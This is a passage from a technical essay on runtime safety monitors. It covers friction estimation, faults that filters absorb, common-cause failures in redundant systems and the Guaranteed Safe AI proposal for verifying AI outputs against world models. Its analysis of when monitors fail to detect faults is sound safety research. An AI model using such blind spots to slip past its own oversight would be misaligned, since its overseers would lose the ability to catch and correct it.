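A braking tyre turns slightly more slowly than the car's speed implies, and engineers call the difference slip. At low slip, the braking force rises with slip in much the same way on dry and wet roads. The forces diverge only near the point where the tyre can't provide any more. Ojala (2026) therefore notes in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* that available friction is generally observable only at the limits of tyre grip.

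In the braking car, a command for 2 m/s² produces about 2 m/s² on both the dry road and the wet one. A command for 5 m/s² produces 5 on the dry road and 4 on the wet one, so the mismatch appears only when the command exceeds 4 m/s², and most drivers rarely brake that hard.

Some methods try to infer the friction limit from small differences at low slip. According to Ojala, these estimates tend to be noisy, and the relation between slip and maximum friction doesn't hold on every surface. In *Autonomous Emergency Braking With Driver-In-The-Loop*, Sullivan, Jiang and colleagues (2024) simulated an estimator that relied on ordinary driving. It soon tracked the friction in use at each moment, but its estimate of maximum friction stayed poor and the uncertainty of that estimate did not shrink.

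That estimator at least gave a wide range, but others output a single number that may look like a measurement. The friction estimator in *Estimation of Tire-Road Friction for Road Vehicles* (2019) outputs its starting value of 0.5 until the front tyres' slip angle, the angle between the direction a tyre points and the direction it travels, exceeds one degree. In one test this took 12 seconds. A monitor that used the output during that time would have been checking the model against a preset constant.

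The commands a machine receives can greatly change the detection delay. *Joint Observer Gain and Input Design for Asymptotic Active Fault Diagnosis* (2024) tested 196 constant inputs on one simulated system with one fault. Detection took a single step with some inputs and at least 42 steps with others.

### Errors that the estimator absorbs

The estimate in a residual check follows the sensor, so if the sensor develops a constant error, the estimate moves towards the wrong reading and the residual shrinks.

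Suppose a parked car is 30 m from a wall, and its filter has settled on the correct distance. The distance sensor then starts to read 2 m too long. The filter's gain is 0.2, so each correction moves the estimate a fifth of the way towards the reading. The table leaves out noise.

| Corrections since the fault began | Estimated gap | Residual | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.00 m | 2.00 m | 0 m |
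| 1 | 30.40 m | 1.60 m | 0.40 m |
| 5 | 31.34 m | 0.66 m | 1.34 m |
| 10 | 31.79 m | 0.21 m | 1.79 m |
| 20 | 31.98 m | 0.02 m | 1.98 m |

If the alarm threshold is 1.2 m, the residual exceeds it for only three samples. A monitor that requires four such samples in a row raises no alarm. At ten samples per second, a system that returns control as soon as the alarm clears would do so after 0.3 seconds, when the estimate is already about 1 m wrong and still getting worse.

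Varga uses the term "strong fault detectability" for faults whose effect on the residual lasts as long as the fault does. The sensor error lacks this property, as the filter's arithmetic shows. If bₖ is the sensor's error at sample k, the residual follows

rₖ₊₁ = 0.8rₖ + (bₖ₊₁ − bₖ).

Only changes in the sensor's error affect the residual, and the effect of each change shrinks by a fifth per sample. If the error grows by 0.02 m per sample, the residual levels off at 0.02/0.2 = 0.1 m, far below the threshold. After 100 seconds, the sensor and the estimate are both off by about 20 m.

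A lower gain preserves the evidence for longer. With a gain of 0.05, the residual from the sudden 2 m error is still about 1.2 m after ten corrections. But the filter then responds more slowly to real changes that its model doesn't predict, such as the wall starting to move because it is actually the back of a lorry.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends adding a suspected sensor bias to the quantities that the filter estimates. This works if other measurements can distinguish the bias from the true value. They can't for the parked car, because a reading of 32 m fits a gap of 30 m with a bias of 2 m just as well as a gap of 32 m with no bias. The filter would attribute the 2 m difference partly to the gap and partly to the bias, according to the uncertainties its designers had assigned them.

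### Robust bounds make the monitor less sensitive

A model that covers more conditions makes the proof more robust, but a monitor derived from it must also accept more behaviour as normal.

Suppose the car brakes fully on ice, which limits its deceleration to 2 m/s², and its speed sensor may be wrong by up to 0.1 m/s. The monitor compares the latest speed reading with the one at the start of braking. Each reading may be wrong in either direction, so the monitor is certain to detect the ice only once the true drop in speed is more than 0.4 m/s smaller than the smallest drop the model allows.

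| Deceleration the model allows | Stopping distance the proof requires from 20 m/s | Time by which the monitor must detect the ice |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 25 m | 0.1 s |
| 4 to 8 m/s² | 50 m | 0.3 s |
| 2.5 to 8 m/s² | 80 m | 0.9 s |

The widest model gives the car the most room, but the car still needs 100 m to stop on ice and may travel 17 m before the alarm. If the car could brake at 2.4 m/s² on the ice instead of 2 m/s², detection with that model could take more than four seconds.

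*Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis Capabilities for Wind Turbine Hydraulic Pitch Systems* (2023) gives a formula for the same conflict in the hydraulics that adjust the angle of a turbine's blades. To support a safe conclusion, a fault must be larger than the worst combined effect of parameter errors and disturbances on the residual, divided by the residual's sensitivity to the fault; smaller faults may stay masked. The paper adds that such bounds are often conservative, so the monitor may miss faults that a less cautious threshold would catch. *Fault Detection and Isolation of Uncertain Nonlinear Parabolic PDE Systems* (2022) likewise guarantees detection only for faults above a minimum size, in systems that vary in space as well as time.

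The command can also affect the width of the bounds. In *Plug-and-play fault diagnosis and control-reconfiguration* (2014), the detection threshold depends partly on the control input, and a large input can make a fault harder to detect. For example, if the car's braking force is uncertain by 10%, the monitor must tolerate a difference of 0.8 m/s² during full braking but only 0.1 m/s² during gentle braking at 1 m/s². A slightly dragging brake that adds 0.3 m/s² would be visible only during the gentle braking, but the wet road is visible only during the hard braking, so no single command is best for detecting every fault.

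Some filters widen their own bounds during operation. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes a common response to a faulty sensor, which is to assume more noise in its readings and give them less weight. This protects the estimate, but it may also stop an alarm even though the fault remains. If the filter doubles the residual's assumed standard deviation, a residual that counted as four standard deviations now counts as two.

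An alarm can use a tighter bound than the proof does. The car could keep the 50 m margin that covers wet roads and also run a second monitor with the dry-road bound, whose alarm only slows the car. This monitor would respond to every wet road, so the designers would have to decide whether the earlier warning justifies so much slow driving.

### Active probing

If the situation doesn't exercise a component, the system can exercise it deliberately, which engineers call active fault detection. *Optimal Active Fault Detection in Inverter-Based Grids* (2022) adds a small perturbation to a power converter's normal commands. The algorithm chooses the perturbation that maximizes the difference between the measurements expected from a healthy system and a faulty one within a set number of steps. A limit on the perturbation's size protects normal performance, and the designer has to weigh faster detection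 against larger control errors.

For the braking car, the test must command a deceleration of more than 4 m/s² to distinguish a dry road from a wet one. With the same speed sensor, the readings are certain to differ once the true drops in speed differ by more than 0.4 m/s.

| Test command | Deceleration, dry and wet | Test must last longer than | Speed lost by then on a dry road |
|---|---|---|---|
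| 3 m/s² | 3 and 3 m/s² | No duration is enough | – |
| 5 m/s² | 5 and 4 m/s² | 0.4 s | 2.0 m/s |
| 6 m/s² | 6 and 4 m/s² | 0.2 s | 1.2 m/s |
| 8 m/s² | 8 and 4 m/s² | 0.1 s | 0.8 m/s |

The hardest braking test reduces speed the least because it ends soonest, but it is also the most unpleasant for passengers and the most likely to surprise the driver behind. The gentle test at 3 m/s² would still reveal ice that limits braking to 2 m/s².

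The shape of the test signal matters as well as its size. *Input Design for Model Discrimination and Fault Detection via Convex Relaxation* (2013) describes a test signal, designed for a wind turbine, that distinguished normal from faulty conditions with high probability. With a step input, which is common in practice, the method couldn't tell them apart.

Sullivan and colleagues designed a controller that can test a road's grip even while the car is cruising at constant speed. It drives the rear wheels towards the limit of grip while the front wheels apply an opposing force, so the car as a whole follows the driver's request. In a simulation of a Jaguar XE, the controller identified the tyre's behaviour in 0.5 seconds. A complete test took about 2.5 seconds, mostly to transfer control of the wheels smoothly and return it. At 20 m/s, the car travels 50 m in that time.

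The method uses extra energy, so the controller tests only when it predicts that a test will reduce its uncertainty. Because a tyre at its limit responds less to steering, the controller also doesn't test if it predicts that the car could become unstable. The test needs spare grip. When the simulated road changed from snow to wet, the driver's request left too little grip for a test, so the car couldn't identify the new surface at that point. The simulation covered only straight driving, so it doesn't show how well the method works in bends.

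Regular tests can make an undetectable fault detectable in Harirchi and Ozay's sense. If the controller must brake at 8 m/s² for 0.2 seconds at least once a minute, records in which the car never brakes are no longer permitted. The monitor will then detect a wet road within about a minute, provided the road stays wet for the whole period. It can still miss a wet patch between two tests.

### Other remedies and their costs

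Extra sensors can measure the hidden variable directly. Sullivan and colleagues note that sensors in the tyres can measure the forces that determine friction, but consider them too expensive and impractical for mass-produced cars. Cameras are cheaper, but a camera that correctly recognises a wet road still leaves most of the uncertainty about friction, because the road's maximum friction coefficient can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. At 20 m/s, the stopping distance is about 68 m at the low end of that range and 23 m at the high end.

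A car could also use measurements from other cars. Ojala's method, FrictionMap, selects the moments in a recorded drive when a tyre slipped enough to reveal its limit, and fits a curve of friction along the route. Cars could share these maps, so that those behind could use measurements from one car's hard braking. Ojala has tested the method only in simulation. A map also requires a car to have reached the limit nearby, and it becomes outdated when the weather changes.

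A monitor can detect slow drift by comparing the suspect sensor with a reference that the sensor can't influence. The patent *Integrated inertial/GPS navigation system* addresses the risk that a slow GPS error will contaminate a combined position estimate before anyone notices. Its algorithm analyses residuals over long intervals before applying GPS corrections to the inertial position. The patent describes the result as extremely reliable, but this is the inventors' own assessment.

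Such tests take time because the drift has to outgrow the errors of the reference. Suppose a distance sensor drifts by 0.2 m/s, the reference drifts by at most 0.05 m/s, and noise changes the measured difference between them by up to 0.75 m either way. To avoid false alarms, the threshold has to start at 0.75 m and grow by 0.05 m/s. Detection can then take up to 15 seconds, when the threshold is 1.5 m and the drift has produced a difference of at least 2.25 m, which noise can reduce to 1.5 m. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022) reports the same delay for an earlier method that averaged residuals. A false satellite signal shifted the position by 5 m/s, so the position was 75 m wrong by the time of the alarm. The paper calls this delay unacceptably long for an automated ground vehicle.

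Designers can also tighten the bounds by restricting where the machine operates. If the car may drive itself only when the temperature is above 5 °C, they might exclude ice from the model. The assumed minimum deceleration then rises from 2 to 4 m/s², the required stopping distance from 20 m/s falls from 100 m to 50 m, and the monitor can respond to smaller losses of braking. However, the car often can't drive itself in winter, and its safety now also depends on a thermometer that measures the air rather than the road. After a cold night, a shaded bridge may still be icy when the air is above 5 °C.

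### What an operator may conclude when there is no alarm

When a model monitor raises no alarm, the operator can conclude that the measurements so far are compatible with the model. If the machine also has a safety proof, Mitsch and Platzer's theorems imply that it is safe at the latest sample and will stay safe as long as its behaviour fits the model. This assumes that sensor errors stay within their stated bounds. The theorems do not imply that future behaviour will fit the model.

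If a fault is T-detectable and the monitor has checked the latest T samples without an alarm, the operator can conclude that the fault was absent from at least one of them. With a statistical monitor, the absence of an alarm is stronger evidence against a fault when the fault would have been more likely to trigger one. Suppose one road in ten is wet. An hour of cruising without an alarm leaves the probability of a wet road at 10%, because an alarm would have been just as unlikely on a wet road. If the car then does a braking test that detects 95% of wet roads and gives a false alarm on 1% of dry ones, a normal result lowers the probability to about 0.6%.

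That result applies to the stretch of road where the car braked, and it becomes less useful as conditions change. Sullivan and colleagues' estimator therefore discards what it has learned about the tyres and the road whenever the rain sensor's reading changes. Ice that forms on a clear night does not change that reading, so the estimator would keep the old value, with the same confidence, until another test or a hard stop contradicted it.

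## When monitor, controller and fallback share the same mistake

Even when a mismatch is visible in the measurements, a monitor can miss it if it interprets them with the same wrong assumption as the controller. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when two or more safeguards fail for the same reason. Runtime assurance is vulnerable to these failures because one team often builds the controller, the monitor and the fallback from the same documents.

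### What the components may share

Each row of the table describes one error in the braking car that disables both detection and recovery.

| What they share | Error | Effect on the monitor | Effect on the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | The model assumes dry-road braking on a wet road | It calculates a stopping distance of 25 m, but the car needs 50 m | It starts to brake 27 m from the obstacle |
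| Training data | Labels mark the sides of white lorries as sky | It accepts a lorry across the road as a normal clear view | It looks for free space and steers towards the lorry |
| Sensors | The radar reads 10 m too long | It allows for 10 m of road that isn't there | It starts to brake at a reading of 27 m, with 17 m left |
| Preprocessing | A filter removes echoes from stationary objects as clutter | It never receives the echo from the obstacle | It may choose a stopping place that the obstacle occupies |
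| Requirements | The documents mention only obstacles straight ahead | It doesn't check for crossing traffic | It may stop the car in the path of a crossing vehicle |
| Computing hardware | The shared computer freezes | It stops checking | It can't send a braking command |
| Designers' beliefs | Everyone assumes that the brakes stay cool | Its threshold assumes full braking force | It needs more room after a long descent has heated the brakes |

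Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give a real example of faulty preprocessing. In October 2008, an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because of a poor algorithm for removing spikes from data on the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). Airbus protects its flight control software by using differently designed versions, but this algorithm did not have that protection.

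Designers can find a shared computer or sensor in a wiring diagram and add a second one. A shared belief is harder to find because it doesn't appear in any diagram, and it can influence all the other things that the monitor, controller and fallback share. For example, designers who believe that the brakes stay cool will probably write equations without temperature, record no hot-brake data and fit no temperature sensor.

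### The arithmetic of joint failure

Suppose the primary controller fails on one in 10,000 demands (situations that require a safe response, such as an obstacle ahead), and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of those failures. If the two fail independently, the controller fails unnoticed on one in ten million demands.

Now suppose that 1% of the controller's failures come from an assumption that also makes the monitor miss them. These failures occur once in a million demands. The other 99% add about one unnoticed failure in ten million demands. The total is 1.1 unnoticed failures per million demands, about eleven times the rate if the controller and monitor failed independently.

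In general, the probability of an unnoticed failure is

p × [c + (1 − c) × m],

where p is the controller's failure rate, c is the share of its failures that also blind the monitor, and m is the share of the remaining failures that the monitor misses. The table uses p = 1 in 10,000.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of the rest | Monitor misses 1 in 100,000 of the rest |
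|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 0.1% | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 9.9 million |
| 1% | 1 in 910,000 | 1 in 999,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 99,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

If a common cause accounts for 1% of failures, making the monitor a hundred times better reduces the risk by only 9%. Cutting that share to 0.1% reduces the risk by more than 80%, even with the original monitor.

The fallback can also share the controller's errors. The car needs both an alarm and a working fallback, so an error that disables either one is enough to cause an accident. If 1% of the controller's failures happen on ice that also makes the fallback's stopping distance too short, the risk is at least one in a million even with a perfect monitor.

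Designers rarely know c. In this example, a team would need to test about a million realistic demands to expect even one shared failure. If the team also bases its test cases on the shared assumption, for instance by testing only on dry roads, it may never see one.

### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

One way to avoid shared errors is N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a vote among the results selects the output. Estimates of its reliability used to assume that programs written independently would also fail independently.

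Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the project with each other. Each program had to determine whether radar data justified launching an interceptor missile. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program was given a different set, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program.

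Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, too large to be explained by chance. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

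Pairs of programs differed greatly in how often they failed together, so an average over many pairs is a poor guide to the particular pair in a machine. Program 25 failed on 97 inputs, and program 3, from the other university, failed on 94 of the same inputs. If program 3 had been a monitor for program 25, it would have been wrong on 97% of the inputs where program 25 failed, despite a reassuring overall error rate of 0.23%. Programs 6 and 22 failed together 15 times, close to the 11 expected if their failures were independent.

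Some of the shared faults came from similar misunderstandings of the mathematics. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can calculate the angle between them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer checked for only one of these values. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson found no ambiguity in the specification that would explain the shared faults. The programmer with the most experience of real-time systems made several errors that also appeared in other programs.

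The experiment covered only one problem, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misrepresenting the work. The original paper claims only that several versions together may be less reliable than they would be if they failed independently, not that they are useless. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) report that experiments by other researchers confirmed the result.

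### Ariane 5: a backup with the same software

The first Ariane 5 rocket had two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement. One was active, and the other ran as a backup that the main computer would switch to if the active one failed. Both had the same hardware and ran the same software, which came almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reports that during the launch on 4 June 1996, the software was still running a calculation that aligns the inertial reference units before launch and has no purpose after lift-off. One of its results depended on horizontal velocity, which built up five times faster on Ariane 5 than on Ariane 4. The software tried to store this result as a 16-bit integer, but it exceeded the maximum of 32,767.

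The backup's software detected the error and shut the unit down, as its specification required. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit did the same. The main computer had no working unit to switch to and interpreted the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke up about 39 seconds after the start of the ignition sequence.

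Both units detected the error correctly, but shutting down was the wrong response. Shutting down a unit makes sense after a random hardware fault, because the other unit is probably healthy. If each unit had a one-in-1,000 chance of such a fault during a flight, both would fail in about one flight in a million. But on this trajectory the software error was certain to occur in every copy, so adding more backups would not have helped. The Inquiry Board traced the shutdown rule to a culture that considered only random hardware failures. It recommended that such units keep sending their best estimates instead of stopping.

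Tests of the units also left out Ariane 5's trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to omit it from the units' specification. Simulations of the whole flight used software stand-ins for the units, and the Board concluded that the failure could have been detected if the real units had been included. The corrective measures listed in ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* include a review of how the rocket manages double failures.

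### Learned components

Neural networks can share errors through their training data, even if different teams design them. This may be why disagreement among three controllers revealed so few failures in Huang and colleagues' surgical tests, although the score used may also have measured disagreement poorly. The tests did not measure how often two networks fail on the same input, so they are weaker evidence of shared errors than the results from the 27 programs.

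Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, accept that groups of perception networks are generally more reliable than single ones. But they consider it naive to multiply two failure probabilities of one in 10,000 and claim a joint probability of one in 100 million. Some situations are hard to interpret, and all the networks may fail on them together. Their example is a pedestrian whom another car throws under the wheels of a self-driving car, as happened in San Francisco. It's doubtful that any network's training data included such a case.

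A system can also lose the advantage of having different sensors when it combines their results. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car had cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light). The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as "vehicle", "other" or "bicycle", so the tracker never established where she was going. Bloomfield and Rushby note that developers now use better methods to combine sensor results, but that nobody knows how to guarantee that these methods work correctly.

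Language models have made it much cheaper to produce extra versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with generating many versions from one specification. The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment shared faults even though 27 different people wrote them. If one language model writes all the versions, the model's tendencies are a further source of shared faults, so being able to produce versions cheaply is no reason to expect their faults to be independent.

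### Simple guards that work differently

Bloomfield and Rushby instead propose trusting learned components as little as possible and surrounding them with simpler components called guards. An assured guard is one that doesn't use machine learning. For example, an ordinary navigation system can check whether a drone is still inside its permitted airspace, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back, regardless of how the drone's neural network works.

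A self-driving car is harder to guard because the guard must track other road users. In some designs, the guard checks the primary controller's planned actions against the same world model the controller uses. If the perception network misses a pedestrian, she is missing from that model, and the guard approves a path that would hit her. Giving the guard its own sensors and perception network removes the shared model, but the two models will sometimes disagree when nothing is wrong, which causes false alarms. Engineers also can't verify the guard's network any better than the original.

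The guard can avoid machine learning if it only detects objects directly ahead and brakes. Such a guard is easier to verify but covers fewer hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking systems gave some protection against rear-end collisions but none against side collisions at junctions.

They therefore suggest several layers, as in a nuclear power station, where an operational system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and a simple, thoroughly verified system shuts the reactor down if the others fail. In a car, the middle layer could be a learned safety system that handles most of the primary controller's errors smoothly, so that the crude emergency brake rarely has to act. This makes the car more comfortable, but the safety argument relies on the brake alone and is only as strong as the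 brake's coverage of possible accidents.

The easiest remedy may be to change the task. A shuttle bus on its own track doesn't need to recognise cyclists.

### The "possibly perfect" monitor

Littlewood and Rushby show how a simple guard can support a numerical safety claim without assuming that failures are independent. The work began with the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the UK, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. One has about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it was free of faults. Its permitted failure rate was one in 1,000 demands. The other system is hard-wired and much simpler, and may have no design faults.

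Two ordinary systems can fail together because some demands are harder than others, even if neither system affects the other. Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, and that each system fails on 10% of the hard demands and none of the easy ones. Each then fails once in 1,000 demands. If their failures were independent across all demands, both would fail on the same demand once in a million. Instead, both fail on 10% × 10% = 1% of the hard demands, which is one in 10,000 of all demands, or a hundred times as often.

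Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by using a different quantity for the simple system, the probability that it is imperfect. A perfect system, in their sense, never violates its critical safety requirements, however long it operates. Call the complex system A and the simple one B. The argument has three steps:

1. The whole system can fail only if A fails on a demand and B is imperfect, because a perfect B would have acted correctly.
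2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever A does.
3. B was either perfect or imperfect before the demand arose. If the two probabilities are known, a failure of A on one demand gives no information about B's perfection, so they can be multiplied.

The probability of a joint failure is therefore at most p_A × p_B, where p_A is A's failure rate and p_B is the probability that B is imperfect. Hard demands no longer matter, because the bound holds even if an imperfect B fails every time A does.

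A monitor with a one-in-1,000 probability of imperfection (p_B) has at least a 99.9% chance of handling any number of demands without a failure, because it is probably perfect, whereas a monitor that fails on one in 1,000 demands has only about a 0.005% chance of handling 10,000 without a failure. If the first monitor is imperfect, though, it may fail often. Engineers can't estimate p_B by counting failures, because a single failure proves that the monitor is imperfect, and Littlewood and Rushby say that it must then be replaced entirely. The estimate is a degree of belief based on the monitor's simplicity, proofs about its design and tests without failures. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible.

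In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a "quasi-perfect" system, which may fail, but so rarely that it is perfect for practical purposes.

For a controller that fails once in 10,000 demands and a monitor with a one-in-1,000 probability of imperfection, the bound is one in ten million. The naive calculation gave the same figure, but this bound holds without assuming that failures are independent. It still depends on the safety requirements being right, and assessors may doubt that they are. If the controller fails in tests, assessors may suspect that its developers misunderstood the task, and they should then trust the monitor less too.

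Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that some common cause defeats both systems. The risk is then at most about

C + P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates of A's failure rate and B's probability of imperfection. In their example, C is one in 100,000, P_A is one in 1,000 and P_B is one in 100, so the total is two in 100,000. Improving P_B to one in 10,000 would only halve it, because C would remain. They note that assessors in the UK commonly refuse to accept claims below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 for any system, because some doubt about shared assumptions always remains.

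A wrong world model belongs in C, not in P_B, because the monitor's software can be faultless while its value of b is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby make the same distinction. A monitor can check a condition perfectly, but the condition represents the outside world more accurately in some situations than in others, so they measure the condition's accuracy as a reliability.

In May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, stalled repeatedly. A monitor on the aircraft treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, on the assumption that a real aircraft wouldn't roll that fast. When the aircraft did, the monitor worked exactly as its requirements specified. It registered a failed data connection and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

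### Why trials cannot prove one failure in a billion hours

Littlewood and Rushby explain why aviation sets a limit of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about ten million hours. If ten systems each have ten ways to cause a catastrophe, and none of these hundred failures should occur in the fleet's lifetime, each may occur at most once in about a billion hours.

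To show this with 95% confidence by trials alone, a team would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running 10,000 copies day and night would still take 34 years. A million cars that each drove for an hour a day would reach the total in about eight years, but the public would be using an unproven system throughout. Any significant change to the software during the trial would weaken the evidence from earlier hours.

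Simulated hours are much cheaper, but they can't test the simulator's assumptions. A simulator that uses 8 m/s² for every road will show the car stopping in 25 m on every run.

Testing the controller and the monitor separately doesn't solve the problem either. Butler and Finelli consider program versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. Two independent versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. But if the true rate of joint failures were a thousand times higher, once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would still have about a 92% chance of showing none, and the team might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. Experiments can therefore refute independence, as Knight and Leveson's did, but they can't establish it at the level that aircraft require.

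Evidence from analysis makes trials more useful. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that without such evidence, a system that has run for n hours without failure has only about a 50% chance of running for another n without failure. But if engineers are already 95% confident that it has no dangerous faults, n hours without failure make another 10n likely. A failure-free test of 10,000 hours can then justify 100,000 hours of operation in the first year, when few copies are in use, and that year's record can help justify the next year's operation.

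The initial 95% confidence has to come from a thorough understanding of how the system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for most learned components. Such an understanding is more realistic for a simple monitor, but the confidence must also cover the monitor's model.

### Wrong requirements and what the standards ask

Separate teams can't correct an error in a requirement they all receive. If the specification wrongly gives 8 m/s² as the worst-case deceleration, ten teams may write different monitors that all accept the same dangerous command.

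Littlewood and Rushby describe a case in which a flawed requirement made a working monitor useless. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 was flying from Hong Kong to London when two of its engines stopped for lack of fuel, although other tanks still held plenty. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one judged healthier was supposed to send the commands. Both had faults, and the chosen one couldn't transmit its correct commands to the pumps. A separate device measured low fuel levels, but the warning computer was designed to ignore it unless both control computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

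The designers misjudged how to tell whether a control computer was healthy, and that mistake affected both the pumps and the warning. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the monitor should have checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. This check is based on the aircraft's safety needs rather than the pump software's tasks, and it could have raised an alarm much earlier in the flight. But it would still have depended on accurate fuel sensors.

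Aviation standards support the use of simple monitors. Bloomfield and Rushby cite F3269-17, an ASTM standard for unmanned aircraft, as endorsing the principle that conventional components, verifiable by established methods, should check learned ones during operation. According to Littlewood and Rushby, the aircraft guideline ARP4754 suggests that a system needing Level A assurance, the strictest, can combine a Level C main component with a Level A monitor. The team can then concentrate its most expensive verification on the monitor, which is the smaller component.

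Littlewood and Rushby caution that software guidelines focus on whether programs meet their specifications, but that critical software usually meets them and the faults are often in the specifications themselves.

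## Runtime checks on broad world models for AI systems

The world models discussed so far describe one machine and its immediate surroundings. Some AI researchers want to use the same arrangement for far more general AI systems. The model would then have to cover everything the AI's actions might affect, such as a power grid, a supply chain or people's health. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out this proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and argue that tests can find unsafe behaviour but can't show that none is left, so developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to provide a quantitative guarantee.

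### The proposal

The guarantee comes from three components. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the outputs against both. An output takes effect only if it passes this check. Like the primary controller in Simplex, the AI can be a neural network that nobody understands.

The verifier may prove that the AI never violates the specification, or it may only put an upper limit on the probability of a violation. Either result is relative to the world model. Engineers can write the model by hand for simple environments, but an AI would have to help build it for complicated ones. Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of world model by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom, a causal model that human experts have fully audited is higher,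 and a model derived from the laws of physics with a formal proof is higher still.

The model should also represent its own uncertainty. It can use probabilities where they are available. Otherwise, as with much human behaviour, it can specify a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must then show that the AI is safe for every one of them. The car model that allows any deceleration between 4 and 8 m/s² works this way.

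Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the system during operation for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and disabling the AI if they appear. The system also needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state, since switching off a car's controller at speed would be dangerous. In their example of a self-driving car, monitors check the model's assumptions about operating conditions and engage the backup before those assumptions fail. The backup has fewer safety requirements and its own world model, which assumes less about the surroundings.

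Giving the backup a separate model reduces the risk of a common-cause failure. If the backup assumes only 2 m/s² of braking, its proof still applies on an icy road where the main model is wrong. But the AI must then always keep enough room to stop that slowly, so the backup's cautious assumptions restrict normal driving too.

### How errors add up over time

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how errors in the world model weaken a guarantee. Suppose that a proof covers n steps, and that the model is wrong at each step with a probability of at most ε. The AI then meets the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

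(1 − ε)ⁿ.

| Chance of a model error per step (ε) | 100 steps | 10,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 37% | Practically 0% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.99% | 99% | 37% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.9999% | 99.99% | 99% |

At ten decisions per second, 10,000 steps last about 17 minutes. An AI that made one decision per second for a year would take about 32 million steps, and ε would have to be about one in three billion for the formula to give 99%.

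The formula requires ε to be an upper limit on the chance of an error at each step, given no earlier errors. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the guaranteed probability of no errors in n steps is 1 − nε. Over 10,000 steps, that is 99% if ε is one in a million, but zero if ε is one in 10,000. The true probability can also be much higher than the formula gives, because many errors persist from one step to the next. If one trip in 10,000 is entirely on a wet road and the rest are on dry roads, a dry-road model is right throughout 99.99% of trips, however many steps each trip has.

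Estimating ε is harder than using it. To show with 95% confidence, by trials alone, that ε is at most one in a million, a team would need about three million independent steps without an error, under conditions like those of deployment.

A runtime check can improve these figures. Suppose ε is one in 10,000, the monitor detects nine out of ten model errors before they cause harm, and the backup always works. Over 10,000 steps, about 63% of runs encounter a model error. The backup ends 57% of all runs early but safely, while about 6% continue with an undetected error. At least 94% of runs therefore stay safe, compared with 37% without the monitor. The detection rate would have to come from tests, so the result is no longer a purely mathematical guarantee.

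Developers can also limit how long the AI operates. At the end of each period, the AI must pass verification again or hand over to a safe mode. This makes verification easier because the verifier has to cover fewer future steps, but it doesn't reduce the accumulated risk by itself. With an ε of one in 10,000 per step, a 100-step period has a 99% chance of being safe, but a hundred such periods in a row have only a 37% chance of all being safe. Repeating the verification reduces the risk if developers use it to correct the model, or to stop using the model where it no longer fits.

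### The dispute over broad models

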